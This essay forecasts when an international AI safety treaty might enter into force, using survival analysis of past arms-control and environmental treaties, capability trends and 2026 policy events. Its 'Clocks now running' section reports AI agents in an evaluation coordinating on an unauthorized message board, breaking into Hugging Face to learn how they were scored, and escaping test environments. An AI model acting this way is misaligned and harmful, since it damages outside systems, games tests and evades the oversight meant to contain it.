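A treaty can be quick because it leaves out reluctant countries or has no inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left a forum in which any state could block a decision. They set a two-year deadline and allowed voting. More than 100 states signed the resulting convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

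Wan and colleagues also sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. At the top level, an independent body can verify what states do. Below that, states report on themselves or can only consult one another when they have concerns. The researchers count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They apply the top level more loosely than they define it, since they include the American–Soviet SALT agreements, under which each side relied mainly on its own satellites.

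The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight. Wan and colleagues did not measure whether these took less time to negotiate, but the history of chemical and biological weapons suggests they might have. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, took under four years, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, took more than two decades. An average across all arms control agreements therefore probably underestimates how long a treaty that depends on inspectors would take.

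## What base rate the durations give for AI

Across nine hazards, the median time from recognition of the danger to a treaty in force is 14.5 years. Counting from November 2023, when the United States, China and other governments jointly acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, a treaty that took the median time would enter into force in 2038. But only six of the nine hazards have a treaty, and other defensible starting dates move the median to 9.6 or 30 years. Individual countries and regions have usually acted much sooner.

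### First rules and treaties

The table gives durations in years. The middle column shows the time to the adoption or publication of the first rule in one country, region or city. For gas, it shows the time to the entry into force of the Treaty of Versailles, which bound only Germany. A dash means the case has no comparable rule. Durations for hazards still without a treaty are censored at 5 December 2026.

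| Hazard and starting date | First rule in one place | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, from Chernobyl, 1986 | – | 0.5 |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, from Castle Bravo, 1954 | – | 9.6 |
| Use of poison gas, from Ypres, 1915 | 4.7, Germany | 12.8 |
| CFCs, from Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | 3.7, US aerosol rules | 14.5 |
| Recombinant DNA, from the Berg letter, 1974 | 2.5, Cambridge ordinance | 29.1 |
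| Possession of biological weapons, from the Geneva Protocol, 1925 | – | 49.8 |
| Extreme AI risk, from the Bletchley summit, 2023 | 0.6, EU AI Act | More than 3.1 |
| Social media's harm to minors, from Twenge's article, 2017 | 5.2, EU Digital Services Act | More than 9.3 |
| All nuclear tests, from Castle Bravo, 1954 | – | More than 72.8 |

The five first rules took between 0.6 and 5.2 years, with a median of 3.7. These figures are a reasonable guide to when some government will act, but a poor one for any particular government. Congress has gone more than 52 years without a general law on recombinant DNA, and the first British rules on asbestos came 33 years after the first warning. The 0.6-year figure makes the EU look faster than it was, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act two and a half years before the summit.

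The treaty column is generous in places too. The Cartagena Protocol ends the count for recombinant DNA, although it deals mainly with trade.

### When governments recognized extreme AI risk

Extreme AI risk here means the danger that an advanced system will help someone kill very large numbers of people, or will escape human control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described part of this risk in *Science* in May 1960, when he warned that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal too quickly for people to step in. His article could count as a first warning because it names a hazard and a mechanism. But no such machine existed then, whereas Molina and Rowland were writing about gases already in millions of spray cans.

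Official acknowledgement came much later. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution mentioned, among many more ordinary concerns, that AI might one day surpass human intellect. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is the best starting point for timing a treaty because both the United States and China signed it, and a treaty that lacked either country would leave out many of the leading developers.

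A government can sign a declaration without being alarmed. Anyone who thinks governments still have not truly recognized the danger would measure the duration from a later event, perhaps the July 2026 break-in described below.

### Keeping unfinished cases in the count

The simplest approach is to ignore the three hazards without a treaty and take the median of the other six, which is 13.7 years. This biases the result downwards, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

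S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every time up to t at which a treaty enters into force

S(t) is the estimated share of hazards still without a treaty after t years. At each step, d is the number of treaties that enter into force at that time, and n is the number of hazards that had gone that long without one. A hazard that still has no treaty counts towards n only for the years it has been observed.

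The Chernobyl convention takes effect at 0.5 years, when all nine hazards are still in the count, so S falls to 8/9, or 0.89. Extreme AI risk leaves the count at 3.1 years and social media at 9.3, so six hazards remain when the Partial Test Ban Treaty takes effect at 9.6 years. S then falls to 8/9 × 5/6, or 0.74.

| Years (t) | Treaty | Hazards still in the count (n) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
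| 0.5 | Early Notification Convention | 9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 9.6 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 6 | 5/6 | 0.74 |
| 12.8 | Geneva Protocol | 5 | 4/5 | 0.59 |
| 14.5 | Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3/4 | 0.44 |
| 29.1 | Cartagena Protocol | 3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| 49.8 | Biological Weapons Convention | 2 | 1/2 | 0.15 |

The median, the first time at which S is a half or less, is 14.5 years. The curve never reaches zero because the comprehensive test ban has still not entered into force. Allowing for the 3.1 years that AI has already gone without a treaty does not change the median.

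Nine cases are too few to estimate the median precisely. One standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 49.8 years, and others give wider intervals. The curve is also flat between 0.5 and 9.6 years because none of the six treaties came in that period. Taken literally, this flat stretch would implausibly rule out an AI treaty before the middle of 2033.

Assuming the same chance of a treaty each year smooths out the gap. The nine hazards have spent a total of 201.5 years without a treaty and led to six treaties, a rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, the chance of an AI treaty being in force by the end of 2030 is about 11%, and the median lag is 23 years. The same durations give a median of 14.5 or 23 years, depending on how we assume the chance changes over time.

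### What other dates do to the median

The starting dates in the main estimate mark different kinds of events, such as a scientific warning for CFCs, an attack for gas, and an earlier treaty for biological weapons. The next table replaces them with the earliest and latest defensible dates from each history, and keeps the main date where there is no better alternative.

| Hazard | Early start | Main estimate | Late start |
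|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 7.6, Three Mile Island | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Atmospheric tests | 18.2, Trinity test | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Use of gas | 28.5, Hague declaration | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| CFCs | 14.5 | 14.5 | 3.6, ozone hole |
| Recombinant DNA | 30.0, Singer and Soll's letter | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Biological weapons | 49.8 | 49.8 | 6.6, British working paper |
| Extreme AI risk | More than 66.6, Wiener | More than 3.1 | More than 0.4, July 2026 break-in |
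| Social media | More than 20.1, Megan Meier's death | More than 9.3 | More than 5.2, leaked research |
| All nuclear tests | More than 81.4, Trinity test | More than 72.8 | More than 72.8 |
| **Kaplan-Meier median** | **30.0** | **14.5** | **9.6** |

A forecast has to count from the same kind of event for AI as for the other hazards. With the early dates, the median for AI would have fallen in 1990, so that column can't be used as a forecast unless AI is given a more recent first warning than Wiener's. The late dates give early 2036, only about two years before the main estimate, because the median is five years shorter but the count for AI starts almost three years later.

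The median also depends on the end dates used. Counting to adoption or signature instead of entry into force lowers it only to 13.2 years, although the comprehensive test ban then becomes a completed case. The choice of treaty has a larger effect. The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, and many states kept their stocks. If the count for gas runs to the Chemical Weapons Convention instead, that case lasts 82 years and the median doubles to 29.1 years. There is a good argument for using this longer median to forecast a treaty that would restrict which AI systems companies may build, and not just what they do with them.

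### Related cases and missing ones

Several of the nine cases overlap. The two on nuclear testing share a starting date and most of their politics, and the biological weapons case is timed from the treaty that ends the gas case. Dropping the comprehensive test ban and the biological convention leaves seven cases with a median of 12.8 years, so the overlap has little effect on the median. But the nine cases provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

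The Kaplan-Meier method also assumes that unfinished cases resemble the others, except that observation ended before they finished. The comprehensive test ban differs in another way, because any one of 44 named states can keep it from taking effect.

A worse problem is that people compile such lists from hazards with a known regulatory history, so a danger that no government ever addressed is less likely to appear, even as a censored case. For example, the list omits ransomware, a hazard for which even the WannaCry attack of 2017 led to very little international regulation. Adding three hazards that had each gone 20 years without a treaty would raise the median from 14.5 to 29.1 years.

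Hazards that governments dealt with promptly are missing too, because little is written about them. But adding three that each had a treaty in force within two years would lower the median only to 12.8 years. Omitted failures can therefore change the estimate more than omitted successes, so 14.5 years is more likely to be too short than too long as an average for technological hazards in general.

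### How far AI moves while lawmakers work

The older hazards also changed while governments argued, but rarely as fast as AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR times human experts on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

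METR's original paper of March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months. At that pace, the horizon doubles five times, a 32-fold increase, in the 20 months that an average EU law takes from proposal to adoption. The AI Act took 37 months, long enough for roughly a 600-fold increase. Over the 14.5 years of the median treaty, the projected increase is too large to be meaningful, so the trend will break or the measure will stop being useful long before then.

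METR warns that the tasks behind this measure give unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

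Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on tidy test tasks is weak evidence of performance on real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures for their own internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

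This is a strong objection to forecasts of what AI will do next year, but a weaker one to the comparison with law. Even if real task lengths doubled only once a year, they would grow more than eightfold in the time the AI Act took. Other evidence points to faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a November assessment, found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

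Fast progress makes each year of delay more harmful and makes a rule's details go out of date sooner, even if legislators are no slower than usual. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling as training becomes more efficient. One proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggested every couple of months. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a precedent for changing numbers without a new treaty, but not that quickly.

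### Reasons to expect a slower treaty

Rivalry is the most serious obstacle. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, models AI development as a game in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. On most of eight dimensions, Dasdan rates AI as less favourable for coordination than cases where arms control succeeded. Transformative AI also scores higher than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs on a separate index of the severity of coordination problems.

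A computer has checked the proofs, so the mathematics is sound, but the ratings are one person's judgements. The main question is whether racing is the best choice whatever rivals do. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that an uncontrolled system would probably destroy the winner too, each side might prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. The problem would then be trust, which inspections can help build. Rivalry did not prevent the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although it limited the treaty to tests that each side could detect from outside.

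AI is also *dual-use*, meaning that the same system has peaceful and harmful applications. A model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. The League of Nations faced this problem with chlorine, and the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually dealt with it by basing its rules on what a chemical is for. That approach is harder to apply to a model that millions of people use for different purposes, and it does not cover dangers that come from the system itself rather than its user.

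Some limits on AI may be easier to verify than others. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors might therefore count chips more easily than they can search for a hidden laboratory. But nobody yet knows how to test a model thoroughly enough to certify it as safe. A treaty limiting computing power therefore looks much more achievable than one requiring safe models, and negotiators have often settled for limits they could verify.

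### Reasons to expect a faster one

The EU, California and China already have binding rules on AI, so treaty negotiators could draw on existing laws. Companies that must comply at home may also want foreign competitors to face the same limits, as American CFC producers did in 1986. However, these laws have different aims. China's measures deal largely with forbidden content, so a treaty on loss of control could not be based on them.

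Some of the people who would have to comply are asking for limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside testing and for government power to block risky training. Such support can be limited, as DuPont's was in 1986, and Amodei opposes a general pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at that year's World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

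AI also had a conspicuous accident in 2026, the kind that sometimes breaks a deadlock. The response so far tests this argument better than any analogy does.

The obstacles to a treaty limiting AI look stronger than the advantages, because existing laws and willing companies mostly help governments that act alone. An agreement to report serious incidents would avoid much of the problems of rivalry and verification, and could take far less time than the median.

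### Clocks now running

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

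The legal response has relied on existing law. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research.

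No new binding rule has followed in the first four months. To match the speed of the first Chernobyl convention, a treaty on AI incidents would have to be in force by January 2027.

The closest thing to an international response is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which is not binding. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China.

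In the Paris Call, developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also want faster alerts about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for international cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the call lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, since several companies missed the deadline they had accepted at Seoul in 2024. But the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents were voluntary too, and negotiators turned them into law within months of Chernobyl. The Paris text could also become a basis for law if governments use the time to fill in the details.

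On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Of the six completed treaties, only the Chernobyl convention would have met that deadline. At a constant chance of 3% a year, a binding treaty by November 2027 is very unlikely, though governments could meet the request with a non-binding framework. A target date can still help, as it did when governments set 1987 as the goal for a protocol on CFCs and met it after years of preparation.

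### What forecasters and experts expected

A forecast published in 2023 gave at least a 40% chance that an agreement to limit advanced AI would come in time to be useful. It used another researcher's estimate, based on past treaties, of four years from alarm to agreement. It then allowed about six months for entry into force and up to a year for inspections to begin.

The forecaster gave a 44% chance that American policymakers were already alarmed enough to consider extreme measures, and a 54% or 57% chance, depending on the passage, that Chinese policymakers were. If the two were independent, the chance that both groups were alarmed would be about 24%. They were probably not independent, since each government watches the other, but the joint chance could not exceed 44%. The forecaster also gave a 60% chance that such alarm would emerge by 2026 if it had not already.

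The forecast cannot be scored yet. If both governments had been sufficiently alarmed in 2023, its timetable would put working inspections in 2028 or 2029, but by July 2026 efforts towards an international agreement were still "in very early stages", according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The forecaster's assumption about how much time remained was more doubtful. The forecaster used a review of predictions with a median date of 2045 for AI that transforms the economy, and was sceptical that such AI would come soon. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it harder to count on that much time, so 40% now looks too high.

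Experts surveyed in 2024 also had low expectations for treaties. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a *Policy Delphi*, a survey run in rounds to map disagreements rather than force a consensus. Twenty-nine European specialists took part, 22 of them in the first round. About 81% thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 28% expected strong global treaties or governing bodies by the end of the decade, although 86% wanted them.

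The 28% is the share of experts who chose "likely" or "very likely", not a 28% probability. The sample is small and self-selected. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, and only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The experts answered before the 2026 break-in. That event might have made some of them more hopeful about a treaty and others more worried about the pace.

The experts also disagreed about whether law must trail technology. One called the idea "an old argument and not universally true", because a law can state what society expects of products that do not exist yet. Asked what would keep the EU's rules effective as AI changed, they ranked enough staff and money for enforcement above the wording of the law. On that view, the date a treaty enters into force matters less than whether anyone has the staff and money to enforce it.
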